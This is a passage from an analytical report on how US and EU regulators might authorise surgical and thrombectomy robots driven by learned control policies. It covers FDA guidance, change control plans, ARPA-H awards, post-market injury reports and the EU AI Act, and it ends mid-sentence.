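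Surgical robots have mostly been class II devices, the class given in *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), the Federal Register notice of an earlier FDA workshop. A robot authorised through the De Novo route can serve as the predicate for a later 510(k) submission. The FDA granted the De Novo request for Anovo, a robot for gynaecological operations through the vagina, in February 2021. According to a 510(k) summary reproduced by Innolitics, a medical software firm, the maker then used that system as the predicate for a version whose only changes were new scissors and a hook electrode.

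Instruments that measure force can also take the 510(k) route, as da Vinci's force feedback instruments did in March 2026 (K253986). The surgeon feels the force through such an instrument and decides how hard to pull. If a policy used the same sensor, its maker would also have to show that the policy responds correctly to the reading.

Agler warns that adding autonomy can change a device's classification, so that a class II device may need premarket approval. This is probably because autonomy can raise new safety questions under the 510(k) test. For example, if a company adds a learned policy to a catheter robot that doctors already steer by hand, the motors and catheters stay the same, but whether the software recognises a wrong branch is a new safety question.

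If the FDA instead authorized the first such robot through De Novo, the special controls it set would shape the evidence for every later one. For instance, if the FDA required only mean contact force, makers of later robots could show equivalence on a measure that a dangerous peak in force barely changes.

### What the draft covers

In *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, Kelly (2026) reports that the 50-page draft covers latency and stability, control of the instruments' position and motion, and visualization. It also covers software, cybersecurity, wireless technology, clinical data, sterilization, training and labelling. The draft appears to be the first formal guidance on surgical robots from the FDA's device centre, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, an article from Medmarc, which insures medical device companies. Surgeons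 in Sacramento had used a robot in a hip replacement 34 years earlier.

FDA guidance is not binding. A maker can offer other evidence, but then has to persuade the reviewers that it is adequate.

Kelly's list of topics, which is not exhaustive, does not include contact force, but it does include several factors that affect it, such as latency. In a teleoperated robot, latency is the delay between the surgeon's movement and the instrument's. When a learned policy controls the robot instead, the relevant latency is the delay between a change in the scene and the instrument's response, including the time the robot spends finishing its current plan.

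In the rabbit experiment, the robot could take about 0.7 seconds to respond to tissue movement, because it had to finish one plan, compute the next and start moving. An instrument at its speed limit travels 35 millimetres in that time, compared with 4 millimetres during the arm's delay alone.

Stability is also harder to establish for a policy. A control loop is unstable if its corrections make an error grow. Suppose a conventional controller corrects the contact force once per cycle by moving the instrument g millimetres for every newton of error. On tissue of stiffness k, an error eₙ becomes

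eₙ₊₁ = (1 − gk)eₙ,

which shrinks only if gk lies between 0 and 2. With g = 6 millimetres per newton and a stiffness of 0.2 newtons per millimetre, gk is 1.2 and each error is a fifth the size of the one before. On tissue twice as stiff, gk is 2.4. The instrument then presses too hard and too gently in turn, and the error grows by 40% every cycle.

An engineer can calculate this limit in advance for a controller with a known g. A neural network has no single g, because its response to an error depends on everything else in the image. So the developer would have to test for growing oscillations across the full range of tissue stiffness and in many different scenes.

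### Which robots fall outside it

According to Medmarc, the FDA's draft covers teleoperated, software-controlled systems that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. These systems use local teleoperation, in which the surgeon's console is in the same operating room as the part of the robot beside the patient. The draft excludes remote teleoperation, in which the console is anywhere else, as well as autonomous robots and interventional catheters.

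A learned thrombectomy robot is therefore outside the draft guidance's scope, both because it steers catheters and because it acts autonomously. It could also count as remote if a specialist supervised it from another hospital. Even if a doctor controlled the robot, the catheter exclusion would still apply.

The FDA says some of the recommendations may be relevant to autonomous and remotely operated systems. Medmarc does not make clear whether this includes catheters. A thrombectomy developer could still use the parts on latency, software and cybersecurity, which matter for any robot. Guidance written for rigid instruments in the abdomen is less useful for a wire that stores tension along its shaft and can jump when it comes free.

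If the FDA has no guidance specific to a robot, the developer can describe its planned tests in a pre-submission and get written feedback, which Agler says takes 70 days. Before running 3,000 simulated procedures against a 1.5-newton threshold derived from a needle in a rabbit's vein, for example, the developer could ask whether the FDA would accept that threshold.

The boundary between supervised and autonomous robots is also unclear. The guidewire robot was supervised, since it moved only while a clinician held down a button, but it was also autonomous, since the clinician did not choose its movements. The same ambiguity would affect a learned policy that retracted tissue in the abdomen, where the catheter exclusion does not apply.

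A manufacturer has an incentive to call such a robot supervised, because that could bring it under established guidance and make a 510(k) easier. The label should depend on whether a person can recognise a hard push and stop it before the force reaches the limit, since supervision is then a protective measure. If the push is over before anyone can react, the policy controls the force even when someone is supervising.

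### Comments from industry and patient groups

Industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with other agency guidance and address questions about animal testing and simulation, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's report *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. In a letter of 23 November listed by Targeted News Service, the Advanced Medical Technology Association, the device makers' trade group, urged the agency to make the guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive.

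The trade group's request makes sense because the machines vary, and a robot that only holds a camera should not need the same force tests as one that cuts. But a few prescriptive requirements would be useful for learned policies, because developers have so far chosen measures that are hard to compare or that hide the worst cases. Several studies emphasize mean forces, and one thrombectomy study tested its policies on only two patients' anatomies. Requiring developers to report the peak force of every run and the number of separate anatomies would add little work, since a simulator already records both.

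The case for limiting cybersecurity requirements is strongest for a robot whose camera, console and motors are wired together in one room. It is weaker for a learned policy that controls a robot using video, because altered camera images alone made every policy fail in the attack study on phantoms. If the FDA relaxes its requirements for surgeon-controlled robots, it would need to avoid applying the relaxed version to autonomous ones.

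Neither animal testing nor simulation can replace the other. Animal studies are too small to show that a harm is rare. Simulation can run enough trials to do so, but its results may not carry over to tissue, as the guidewire tests in a pig's liver showed.

A regulator could therefore accept a large simulated test if the developer also runs a subset of the cases in a phantom or tissue and compares the forces. Matching success rates would not be enough, since two systems can reach the same target while pressing on the vessel with very different force.

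Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October include finalizing both the surgical robot draft and its guidance on AI-enabled devices. The AI guidance, published in draft in January 2025, covers marketing submissions and the management of devices over their lifetime. A learned surgical robot would probably need to follow it whether or not the robot guidance also applies. Updating the robot's learned control policy after authorization raises separate questions.

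### The December workshop

The FDA held its workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026, in person and online. In the notice for *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the FDA invited manufacturers, regulatory specialists, healthcare providers, patients and the public to describe their experience with robots that have these capabilities. The agenda included terminology, technical considerations, benefits and risks, and future policy, including policy for devices still in development. According to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, the agency has authorized more than 50 robotic systems.

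The draft's scope depends on the word "autonomous", but a level on the autonomy scale does not specify who can stop the machine or how quickly. For force, a more useful description would state which movements the software chooses, which of them a person approves beforehand, and how far the instrument can travel before a person can stop it.

Agler had set out the risks of autonomy in August, in slides for a military health audience. A machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it, as could happen when a guidewire springs free, or it may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy. She also lists automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine over one's own judgment) and the loss of situational awareness when a user has less to do.

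The last two weaken the argument that a supervising clinician makes a policy safe. The better a policy usually performs, the less practice its supervisor gets at noticing failures. A clinician who has watched 200 uneventful procedures might react more slowly than the students in the attack study, who expected something to go wrong.

Agler suggests several possible mitigations: human factors testing, bench tests, animal and clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, and algorithm validation. In ISO 14971's terms, most of these measure how well a risk control works rather than reduce risk themselves. A developer who tests a policy thoroughly learns more about its risk but does not lower that risk without adding a control such as a force cap, a safety filter or a means of stopping.

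Whether a robot's benefits outweigh its risks depends on the alternative treatment. ARPA-H estimates that only 12% of the 335,000 eligible US stroke patients receive a thrombectomy each year, and that more than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that can perform one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a specialist saves 20 of every 100 patients from serious disability and perforates an artery in one, while a robot saves 12 and perforates an artery in three. The robot is worse than the specialist but may be much better than no treatment. If moving patients to a specialist hospital would save 15 despite the delay, the robot is worse than that option too.

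So the FDA could reasonably accept a higher complication rate for a robot that it authorizes only for hospitals without a specialist. But those hospitals are also the least able to treat a perforation, and the robot's complication rate would have to be measured in hospitals like them. A trial with an experienced neuroradiologist in the room would probably give too low a rate.

### Guidance on closed-loop devices

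The closest existing guidance on automatic control dates from 2023 and covers physiologic closed-loop devices. These devices measure something in the patient's body and adjust treatment in response, as an automatic insulin pump does with blood sugar. Agler says this guidance may apply to devices with autonomous functions. Her other examples of such devices include ventilators and anaesthesia systems.

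A guidewire robot also runs in a loop, but it controls an instrument's position rather than a physiological variable, so the guidance does not fit it exactly. What the guidance says about worst-case conditions and fallback (what the device does when automatic control can no longer continue) still applies.

The worst case is usually a combination of extreme conditions. For example, the force that builds up during a robot's delay is the product of stiffness, speed and delay. With a stiffness of 0.2 newtons per millimetre, a speed of 10 millimetres per second and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the force rises by 0.2 newtons. If the stiffness can reach 0.3, the speed 20 and the delay 0.2, a developer who tests each extreme alone will find a rise of at most 0.4 newtons, a third of the 1.2 newtons that all three produce together.

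Fallback is where a thrombectomy robot differs most from an insulin pump. A pump that loses its glucose sensor can return to a preset dose and sound an alarm, which gives the patient time to act. A robot that loses the X-ray image halfway through the brain's arteries has no equally safe default:

- Stopping the motors leaves any tension in the wire, which can still release and drive the tip forward.
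- Withdrawing the wire without an image could pull a snagged device against the vessel wall.
- Handing over to a clinician works only if someone present, or connected remotely, can finish the procedure.

The developer would have to choose a fallback for each stage of navigation and measure the forces while that fallback is running. Stopping may be acceptable in the wide aorta but not while a catheter is pressing against a bend. The published thrombectomy studies measured force while the policy was in control, so they provide little evidence about the forces after a fallback begins.

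### ARPA-H's awards

While the FDA works out its policy, ARPA-H, an agency in the same department, is paying companies to build the robots that the draft excludes. It awarded contracts to seven teams in August 2026, according to Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026). The programme's funding of up to $175.3 million also covers microrobots for other procedures, including one that crawls on hydraulic suction cups.

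The teams' robots move through vessels in different ways, and each way needs a different force test. Philips will receive up to $33.7 million to automate thrombectomy with its existing imaging system (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Wins $33.7M ARPA-H Award to Scale Autonomous Robotic Thrombectomy*). Siemens Healthineers will receive up to $31.1 million for long-distance treatment without direct human input (DAIC, 2026, *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Funding to Develop Remote Endovascular Robotics*). If these robots push a wire from outside the body, friction will make the force at the motor differ from the force at the tip, as it did in the bench experiments.

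Magnendo, which steers with magnets, will receive up to $32 million from ARPA-H, according to MedTech Innovator's *Magnendo Awarded Up to $32M by ARPA-H* (2026). With a magnetic tip, the force on the vessel wall depends on the magnetic field as well as on the push from behind, so a cap on the motor alone would not limit that force.

The Stanford Robotics Center's *SRC Faculty received ARPA-H award for AI-powered micro medical robot research* describes an untethered device that swims through the bloodstream and shrinks clots by compressing them. The award is worth up to $27.2 million. Removing the wire avoids the problem of stored tension, but it also means operators can't pull the device back if control fails.

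ARPA-H ties the money to two milestones. After 24 months, teams must demonstrate autonomous capabilities in a benchtop or biological model. After 60 months, they must demonstrate fully autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers. Neither milestone, as announced, includes a force limit or a maximum complication rate. A team could meet the final milestone in an artificial model, which cannot bleed, or a cadaver, which has no natural blood flow. A robot could therefore succeed in the programme in 2031 with little evidence about injury in living arteries.

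A shared simulator may improve the evidence. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced an award of up to $17.5 million to lead development of an open-source virtual platform where researchers can test stroke robots in a range of anatomies before clinical studies. If the platform includes enough simulated patients, it could address the shortage of test anatomies that weakens the present force results. But developers could also train their policies on it, so some patients would have to stay hidden from them. Otherwise, the scores would only measure how well each policy had learned the test. Every team would also share the simulator's errors, so a wrong friction value could make all the robots falsely appear safe.

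A thrombectomy robot would then need a human study before the FDA could authorize it. The humanitarian device exemption, which requires only that probable benefit outweigh the risk, is not available because it covers only conditions with fewer than 8,000 US patients a year. The Breakthrough Devices Program is more likely to help. It offers priority review and more flexible study design to devices that, among other criteria, treat life-threatening conditions more effectively.

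Even a flexible study would struggle to measure perforations. Suppose that doctors and the robot both perforate an artery in 1% of procedures, and that the developer wants to rule out a robot rate more than one percentage point higher. With the usual 80% chance of success and a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, the trial needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.01² ≈ 1,550

patients in each group, or 3,100 in total. A smaller trial could show whether the robot restores blood flow, but the case that it rarely tears an artery would still rest largely on force measurements from simulators, phantoms and animals.

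## Changing learned software after clearance: the FDA's predetermined change control plans

A company that sells a robot with a learned policy will want to retrain the policy, because every hospital that uses the robot sees patients whose anatomy was missing from the training data. Retraining changes the network's parameters and in effect produces a new controller, so test results and proofs for the old version may not hold for the new one. Only three of Corsi and colleagues' 300 constrained colonoscopy policies satisfied all four safety properties, although the policies differed only in their random starting values. More data can also make a policy worse, as when Chen and colleagues' policies did worse on pig tissue after training with twice as many demonstrations on a suture pad.

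US law ordinarily requires the maker of a device cleared through the 510(k) route to file a new submission before making a major change in intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The test for devices with premarket approval is broader and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Retraining a policy that decides how hard to push a guidewire would almost certainly require a new submission under either test.

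### What a change control plan contains

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get permission in advance for the changes it describes, as part of the device's authorization. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to 2020. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The plans are optional, and the law allows them for any type of device.

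The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance expected after it. The FDA wants only a few changes, each specific enough to test.
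- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it against criteria fixed in advance and deliver the update to users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

Under the protocol, the test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. If the software drives hardware, as in a robot, the maker should also test how the change affects the hardware. The maker should compare each new version with both the original and the previous version. If it compared only with the previous version, small losses could add up. For example, if each update were allowed to raise the peak force by 0.05 newtons, ten updates could raise it by 0.5 newtons.

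If a new version fails the criteria and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. Departing from an authorized plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can then seize it or go to court.

Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. Plans generally shouldn't change the indications for use (the patients and conditions the device is for) either, though the FDA may accept some such changes, such as use with an additional compatible component. In an FDA webinar on the guidance, *Final Guidance* (2025), staff described an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. The plan covered retraining that made the software 20% faster without making it less accurate, but using the system with a different dose of the drug required a new submission.

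### Locked and adaptive software

Locked software gives the same output for the same input until someone updates it, whereas adaptive software keeps learning in use. A device can have a change control plan and still be locked between updates. The FDA also considers plans for software that updates itself, but advises makers to discuss these with the agency first and to limit what the updates may change.

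For a policy that controls force, the most useful limit is one outside the learned software, such as a cap on motor torque that no update can alter. A maker could also restrict how much the network's parameters change in one update. That would be easy to enforce, but a small change in parameters can still cause a large change in force in some situations.

Adaptive software also makes it hard to accumulate evidence. If 3,000 procedures with one fixed policy produce no injuries, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate is about 0.1%. If the policy adapts separately at 20 hospitals, each version is used in only 150 procedures, and its limit rises to about 2%. If the policy changes after every procedure, each version is used in only one procedure.

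It is not clear whether any authorized device that moves an instrument keeps learning in use. Maestro, the camera-moving robot from Moon Surgical, uses learned software and has a change control plan, but it does not update itself. A company employee installs each new version.

### What Maestro's plan covers

The FDA (2025) authorized Maestro's plan with a 510(k) clearance on 27 June 2025. The robot has two motorized arms that hold a laparoscope (the camera used in keyhole surgery) and other instruments. Its ScoPilot feature finds surgical tools in the video and, when the surgeon asks, moves the camera to follow one.

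The plan permits two changes to the model that detects the tools. Moon Surgical may retrain it on new data to recognise existing tool types more accurately and across more brands, and it may add cautery hooks, which cut tissue with electricity. The tests and performance measures are the same as for the tools already cleared. The company tested the cleared model on a separate set of videos that included brands missing from the training data, and required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to meet its specification. This is stricter than requiring the average to meet it, because a small or inconsistent test gives a wide interval and can fail even with a good average.

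The plan does not cover changes to the software that plans the camera's path, or to the limits on speed, acceleration, current and torque. Retraining a model under the plan can still affect motion indirectly. If the retrained model misidentified a tool, the camera could follow the wrong one, at a speed within the unchanged limits. The surgeon might lose sight of the instrument that is cutting, but the robot would not press any harder.

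Maestro is therefore a precedent for updating what a robot recognises, but not for updating a policy that controls how an instrument moves against tissue. Change control plans are also not standard for surgical robots. The FDA record for the da Vinci SP system, cleared in December 2025, shows no authorized plan.

### A hypothetical plan for a navigation policy

Suppose the FDA has authorized a robot whose policy steers a guidewire and catheter from the groin to the internal carotid artery, with an agreed limit on peak force. The maker wants to retrain the policy once a year. A plan might look like this, with all figures invented:

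| Element | Provision |
|---|---|
| What may change | The network's parameters, through retraining on scans of new patients |
| What stays fixed | Inputs, instruments, target vessels, speed limit, torque cap and the clinician's hold-to-run button |
| Frozen test set | Arteries of 300 patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, with ten simulated runs in each |
| Peak force | No run above the force limit, and a 99th percentile at most 0.05 newtons above the original version's |
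| Other performance | Success rate and wrong-branch rate no worse than the original version's |
| Hardware test | A subset of the runs repeated in phantoms with force sensors |
| Rollback | Return to the previous version if a set number of warning events occurs in the first 100 procedures |

The test set has 300 patients, each counted as one observation because runs in the same arteries tend to succeed or fail together. If no patient has a run above the force limit, the maker can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such patients would have at least one run above it in ten runs. A policy could also keep forces low by giving up early, but the criteria for success and wrong branches stop it from passing that way.

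The maker has to keep the simulator the same between updates, as well as the test patients. If an engineer lowered the simulated friction between two updates, the measured forces could fall even if the policy had become rougher. The maker should also test the policy together with any safety filter. Hu and colleagues' filter relies on a model that is accurate near the training demonstrations, and a retrained policy could move the instrument to places where the model is inaccurate.

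A frozen test set becomes less reliable each time the maker uses it to choose between versions. A policy that exceeds the limit in 1% of patients has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-patient test that allows no failures. If the maker trains ten such policies and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require about 530 patients. The plan should therefore state how many candidates the maker may test.

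Under the FDA's text, a maker may repeat a failed test if an analysis shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when a sensor breaks in a phantom, but a maker could also use it to explain away a bad result. The FDA also asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the tests reflect current patients. A maker could meet this request and still compare versions by keeping a frozen test set and adding a group of unseen patients for each update.

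The rollback trigger needs to track an event that is common enough for a change in its rate to be detected. Suppose that perforations normally occur in 1% of procedures and that the manufacturer withdraws an update if there are four or more perforations in 100 procedures. An update that left this rate unchanged would be withdrawn about 2% of the time, but an update that tripled it would stay in use about two times in three.

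Sudden jumps of the guidewire tip might work better, because the robot already tracks the tip on X-ray. If jumps normally occur in 10% of procedures, a trigger of 17 procedures with jumps out of 100 would also give a false alarm about 2% of the time, and it would detect a doubling of the rate about 80% of the time. The maker would still need evidence that jumps are related to injuries.

Extending the route from the neck into the middle cerebral artery would fall outside the plan. The robot would need thinner instruments and a force limit for different vessels, and it would perform a stage of the operation that the FDA had never reviewed. The maker would have to file a new submission, even if the retrained policy passed every test in the old plan.

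A new brand of guidewire is harder to cover in a plan, because it may be stiffer and so deliver more force at the tip for the same push. The FDA lists compatibility with different hardware among the changes that may suit a plan, and Maestro's plan allows for new brands of tool, but Maestro is a camera robot and only has to recognise them. A plan that allowed new guidewires would have to specify a range of stiffness and require the force tests to be repeated across that range.

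### Guidance in progress and the generative AI paper

The FDA has finalized its guidance on changing learned software, but its guidance on what makers should include in their initial submissions for AI-enabled software is still the January 2025 draft. The agency aims to finalize that draft this fiscal year.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI. On its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Formal policy could take years. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and that policy has since emerged through decisions on individual devices.

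The paper rates risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A policy steering a guidewire in the brain would rank near the top on both. But as Covington notes, the paper does not specify what evidence each level requires or how the levels correspond to the existing device classes.

It is uncertain whether such a policy counts as generative AI. The paper's definition, quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), covers models that produce "derived synthetic content" such as images, video, audio and text, while a policy produces movements. But some robot policies, such as the π0 policy in the attack study, build on foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that other developers adapt. A company that built a surgical robot on such a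 model would face the problems the paper raises about third-party models, however the FDA classified the product.

The robot's maker may not know how the foundation model was trained. To address this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could then refer to in their submissions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that developers could submit a file without becoming responsible for any particular device. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a file would not authorize the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to show that its device is safe and effective.

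For a surgical robot, a master file could disclose which robots and tasks the training data covered. It could also disclose whether the developer had published the parameters, since publication would make attacks easier to prepare. The robot maker would still have to run the force tests, because the file could not show how hard the finished robot presses on tissue, which depends on the surgical training, the instruments and the motors.

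The developer may also change the model after the device is on sale. The FDA asks how makers should detect such changes and, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), is considering change control plans as one way to manage anticipated changes. A robot maker can avoid unannounced changes by storing a fixed copy of the model in the robot. Replacing that copy would be a deliberate update, probably larger than the yearly retraining in the hypothetical plan, because it could alter the policy's behaviour in every situation.

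The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if makers monitor their devices closely afterwards. This trade is reasonable for software whose errors are frequent and reversible, but poor for a thrombectomy robot, because in the rollback example even a tripled perforation rate could go unnoticed for 100 procedures.

### What reports after release have shown

The most prominent recent case is that of TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before AI was added to the system in 2021, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. According to the reports,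 at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the cases allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position. In one case, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after injuries to a major artery.

Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the TruDi system in 2024, replied that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the alleged injuries and the system or its AI. It said the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong. Acclarent, which added the AI, denies the allegations.

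The dispute cannot be settled from the reports alone. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, so use of the system would have had to grow about ninefold to explain the increase, unless doctors also became more likely to report problems. Nobody has published the number of operations, so the injury rate before and after the change is unknown. The AI was described as identifying parts of the anatomy and calculating a path between two points, so a wrong instrument position could come from a different part of the system.

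TruDi is also guidance software, so the surgeon moves the instrument and can disregard the screen. The case is therefore not evidence about how learned policies behave, but it shows that a maker or regulator can learn little from injury reports alone after a software change. If a policy moved the instrument itself, a person would have one less chance to catch the error.

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports on AI-enabled devices of all kinds filed between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, about twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules. These early recalls are a reason for caution about plans that let a maker release further versions without another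 review.

Reviewing a plan also takes expertise, because the FDA has to judge tests years before the maker runs them. Reuters reports the agency lost about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main technical unit in early 2025, and about a third of the staff in the unit that writes policy on AI devices. A health department spokesperson said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI-aided devices as to any other product and continues to recruit.

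Better records would make software changes easier to judge. The maker of a robot with a learned policy could compare the rate of hard pushes before and after an update if the robot logged its software version, its estimated forces and every procedure, including the uneventful ones. The June 2025 clearance also allowed Maestro to send event logs and motion data to the cloud over 5G or Wi-Fi.

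## European Union law and the international standards for surgical robots

In the European Union, a medical robot with a learned policy has to satisfy both the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 and the AI Act of 2024, which applies to its artificial intelligence. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer hires a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products against EU law. In the United States, by contrast, one agency decides whether a medical robot may go on sale.

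### Risk class and the notified body

The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that drives a device takes the device's class. A powered surgical robot is normally at least class IIa, and class IIb if it can transfer energy to the body in a potentially hazardous way. Motorised forceps that can tear tissue are therefore probably class IIb. Guidewires and catheters made for the carotid and brain arteries are class III because they touch what the regulation calls the central circulatory system. The motor unit that pushes them stays outside the body, so it could be class IIb if a company sold it separately.

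Another rule could put a learned controller in class III wherever it operates. It covers therapeutic devices, such as closed-loop systems, whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they manage the patient. A policy that steers a wire using X-ray images works in a closed loop, but locating the wire's tip may not count as diagnosis.

A notified body examines the technical documentation of every class III device, but only a representative sample for most class IIb devices. So if a company sold several similar class IIb robots, the notified body might never examine the force tests for one of them.

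The regulation sets no limit on contact force. A thrombectomy developer who proposed a limit of 1.5 newtons would have to justify it, and a notified body could reasonably object that the figure is based on data from a needle in a rabbit's vein.

### When a policy counts as high-risk AI

The AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* notes that most AI-based devices fall into class IIa or higher and therefore meet these conditions. High-risk status under the AI Act does not change a device's class, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains.

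The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". In the recitals (explanatory introduction) to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience do not have a safety function.

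A manufacturer might therefore argue that a policy for steering a guidewire is mere automation. A safety filter with a learned model, like that of Hu and colleagues, would clearly be a safety component, so the filter could be high-risk even though the policy it corrects might not be.

However, the argument for exempting the policy is weak. Under the same recital, the definition should cover systems that could harm people's health, and a policy that can push a wire through an artery plainly could. The Act also covers AI that is itself the medical device, which naturally describes a robot whose main function is to steer autonomously.

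### What the duties mean for a fast controller

A notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the medical device assessment, so the manufacturer does not need a separate procedure. The requirements are general and do not mention force.

The AI Act's risk management rules require tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. A claim such as "the peak force exceeds the limit in fewer than 1 in 1,000 procedures" fits this requirement. A manufacturer can include these tests in the risk management process it already runs under ISO 14971.

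The duty on accuracy is harder to apply because the Act does not define accuracy for a controller. The manufacturer must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. Success rate is the obvious measure, but a doctor choosing between two robots would also need to see peak forces, because in the King's College simulations the policy that reached its target more often also applied more force.

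Robustness under the Act means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in the system's surroundings. A control policy's mistakes can build on each other, unlike those of a program that classifies single scans. The manufacturer therefore has to test whole procedures, with smoke, blood and delayed images, as well as single decisions.

The Act's cybersecurity provisions explicitly mention inputs designed to make a model err, which include attacks like those of Jin and colleagues. The Act requires appropriate measures against such attacks but does not require that a system be immune to them. Authenticating the video and capping force independently of the camera would probably work better than adversarial training, which made the policy in their test perform worse even without an attack.

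Human oversight is least suited to fast controllers. The thrombectomy policy for the brain arteries chose about 7.4 actions a second. The students who watched robots under attack took between 1.8 and 6.3 seconds on average to notice a problem, and in that time such a policy would take 13 to 47 more actions. Fazzari and colleagues' grip policy sets motor voltages 1,000 times a second, so it would issue 500 commands before someone with a half-second reaction time responded.

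*Autonomous Navigation for Robot-assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures* (2023) describes a right to human intervention "which forbids full autonomy". The AI Act is less restrictive, requiring that people can understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it, but not that they approve each action. For a surgical policy, it would be sensible to have automatic limits control force while the clinician watches the route and decides whether to continue.

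The Act also requires that the stop bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". Cutting power to the motor may not achieve this for a guidewire under tension. The manufacturer would have to show both how quickly the motor responds and what the tip does after the stop.

### Retraining and continued learning

Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must tell its notified body about any change to an approved device that could affect safety or performance. The notified body then decides whether the device needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. Retraining a policy that controls force would almost certainly require this notice, as would adding a policy to a robot that doctors now steer by hand. EU guidance on devices certified under the older directives likewise treats replacing required user input with a closed-loop algorithm as a significant change.

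The AI Act is more permissive about planned changes than the Medical Device Regulation. Under the Act, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but changes that the provider planned and that were part of the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Act explicitly applies this exemption to systems that keep learning after sale. The exemption resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, but the Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent.

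In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, and the EU's AI Board tried to close this gap with joint guidance, published as the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). The guidance covers risk, conformity assessment and planned changes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act*). According to Hogan Lovells, the two bodies recommend that changes exempt under the AI Act should not count as changes under the device regulation either.

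That reading is practical but not binding. Hogan Lovells warns that notified bodies tend to be strict, partly because court decisions have increased their liability. A notified body that let a retrained policy through without review could face a claim if the robot later tore an artery. The firm also found no EU guidance on what a plan must contain, and expects any to follow the work of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. Until such guidance appears, a manufacturer would be wise to get its notified body's written agreement to a plan before relying on it.

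The device regulation also requires software to be repeatable. Hogan Lovells points out that if this means giving the same output under the same conditions, a policy that keeps learning cannot comply. Even a locked diffusion policy might not, because it starts from a random action and can return different movements for the same image unless the developer fixes the random numbers. A more workable reading would require repeatable performance, such as the same distribution of peak forces each time the manufacturer runs the test set.

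The AI Act also requires developers of such systems to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a guidewire policy learns from its own procedures and a clinician takes over at every sharp bend, the policy gets little data on sharp bends. It may get worse at them while its average success rate rises from continued training on easy routes.

### The new dates and the proposed reform

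The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. In White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law firm gives two dates:

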